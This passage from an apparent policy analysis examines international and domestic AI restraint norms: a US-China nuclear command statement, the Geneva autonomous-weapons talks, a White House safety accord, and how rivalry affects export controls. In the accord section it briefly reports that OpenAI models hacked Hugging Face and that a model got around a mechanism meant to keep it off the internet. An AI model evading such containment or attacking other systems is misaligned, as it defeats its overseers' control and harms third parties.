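The two presidents gave up very little, because no leader wants to lose command of a nuclear arsenal to a machine. The statement also does not mention AI systems that might warn of an attack or recommend a response, so a president who had six minutes to act on such a system's advice would still be "in control". Neither government can check the other's command systems, and neither would let inspectors near its own. Russia was not a party to the statement.

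The promise still has some value as a focal point, in Schelling's sense, because the line between a human decision and an automatic launch is easy to recognise. It also builds on the existing norm against using nuclear weapons. The organisers of the red lines call already cite it as a principle the two countries have accepted, which shows how campaigners can use a modest promise to ask for a larger one. The evidence suggests that the norm is at an early stage of emergence, since two critical states have accepted it but there is no sign yet of how either would react to a breach.

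Wider promises about military AI have lost support. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible military use. At the next conference, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that signed, while the United States and China declined.

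The texts differed, so some governments may have objected to a particular principle rather than to restraint in general. But none of the principles was legally binding, so the burden of compliance is a less likely reason for the refusals. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries carried on. This norm also seems to be in the emergence stage, and it has moved backwards since 2023.

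### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under the UN convention whose members failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to agree on prohibitions and restrictions on these weapons by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was close to allowing machines to target people on their own (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

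The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the last obvious chance to meet that deadline. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for a legally binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting or being open to negotiations, a weaker position.

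The convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, supporters were offering to negotiate an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, delegates had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

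Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, but Jurist's account of the outcome is similar. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

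The 98 states that supported talks on autonomous weapons make up about half the UN's membership. That is well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to start spreading rapidly, but no such cascade followed. One reason is that these states had not yet accepted a limit on their own forces. Another is the consensus rule, which prevents willing states from going ahead alone. Supporters of a landmine ban got around it only after Canada moved the negotiations elsewhere. The norm against autonomous weapons therefore has enough supporters to be late in the emergence stage, although their commitments are still at an early stage.

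Løvold thinks supporters will now have to look for another forum. The landmine treaty suggests that this could produce a clear rule and some stigma, even without the great powers. It also suggests that the rule would be weakest when states feel threatened, which is when it would matter most. Five members left the landmine treaty when they felt threatened by Russia. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to monitor than mines, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

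### The White House accord

The US government has been more willing to seek promises from its own companies than to make promises to other countries. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the first White House commitments in 2023, did not sign.

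According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the companies made four commitments:

- to build internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test the models' alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks
- to put a dedicated team in charge of those controls
- to have an outside auditor check that the controls work
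- to set up an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

The accord came after a summer of security incidents, including the July breach in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Deutscher notes that several of the promised practices already existed at the six companies. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep the model behind that breach off the internet, but the model got around it.

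The companies made promises that President Trump called "morally binding", but they accepted no penalties for breaking them. They set no dates until 3 December, when they and the administration's AI task force agreed on the following timetable.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
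| 31 January 2027 | Bring the controls up to a minimum internal standard and, if possible, convene the board committee to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date in the table before anyone had audited a model.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A signed agreement reduces the pressure on a government to pass a law, and companies have a reason to sign if they expect a law to be stricter. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race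 would reduce the risks.

Others see the accord as a step towards law. Zuckerberg called it "a start". The companies' representatives are to meet regularly to agree on standards, which legislators could later make compulsory, as California and New York did with safety frameworks. Once companies have hired auditors and formed board committees, a law requiring them will meet less resistance. Courts might also use the accord to decide what a careful developer should have done, although this could also protect companies, as the Responsible Care codes could.

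Floridi's signs that soft law is leading to binding rules help to decide whether the accord is a precursor to such rules or a substitute for them. The accord gives duties to named companies and provides for some monitoring, especially since the companies added dates, but it has no timetable for a binding successor and no announced review date. So far it works mainly as a substitute. A bill that adopted its terms, or an agency with power to see the audits, would be better evidence that it is a precursor. If Congress instead overrode the state laws and left only the accord in place, the case for calling it a substitute would be very strong.

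The record of the chemical and nuclear industries gives little reason to rely on audits that aren't backed by a regulator. The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. It is evidence that a norm of internal checks is spreading among the largest American developers, partly because the government asked for it. That norm may be entering a cascade, but the accord provides no evidence that a norm of holding back models has reached that stage.

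### What rivalry does

The United States and China both say their rivalry prevents them from accepting certain limits. In November 2026 Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Team Human shares the fear that whoever slows down alone will lose, but concludes that the two countries should slow down together. The two sides disagree about whether China would keep such an agreement and whether anyone could check that it did.

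The United States has put more effort into slowing China than into mutual limits. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, loosening some rules in 2025 and tightening others since. Chinese developers have instead rented computing power in foreign data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented computing power abroad.

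Export controls of this kind limit a rival rather than the government that imposes them, so they are not restraint. They could still make restraint easier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states are most likely to race when neither is ahead, so a larger American lead could allow the United States to slow down. But the US government has not offered to use its lead this way. Trump told the United Nations, according to Global Times, that the United States would encourage AI and "not rein it in".

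The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. A government that thinks its rival wants to keep it permanently behind has little reason to accept a pause, since a pause would preserve the gap. In the same model, the state that is behind may race because the leader has stopped.

China presents itself as the supporter of international rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. It calls for both safety and equal access to the technology, and criticises countries that use technological monopolies and export restrictions to hold others back. These ideas appeal to many developing countries, and they would also benefit China, which can't buy the best chips. Each government has therefore promoted rules that would hurt the other more than itself. Neither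 the American controls nor these Chinese proposals set a level of capability at which the government's own developers would have to stop.

China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons but has defined them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it listed the features of an unacceptable system, including that no human can stop it once it has started and that it does not discriminate between targets. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban without giving up the systems it is developing.

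China's domestic rules are better evidence that it is willing to restrain its companies. It requires security assessments, and in September 2025 it published a revised safety framework that discusses the loss of human control over AI. However, the assessments protect the government's authority as well as the public. These rules show that China can impose limits on its developers, which an agreement would require, but they don't show that it would impose limits that gave the United States an advantage.

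Mutual limits on building frontier models have barely reached the emergence stage. Scholars and campaigners in both countries have proposed them, and some of the Chinese scholars who signed the red lines call advise their government. The nuclear statement is a rare case of both governments publicly accepting the same limit on AI, but it restricted something neither wanted to do.

Rivalry has made even the methods of verifying an agreement contentious. Counting and locating chips is one of the least intrusive ways to verify a pause, and Team Human calls for governments to do it. American legislators have proposed building location checks into exported chips to catch smugglers who supply China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold there contained tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means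 of access or control. If the Chinese government sees location checks as a way to enforce an American embargo, it will find it harder to accept them as a way to verify its own compliance with a pause.
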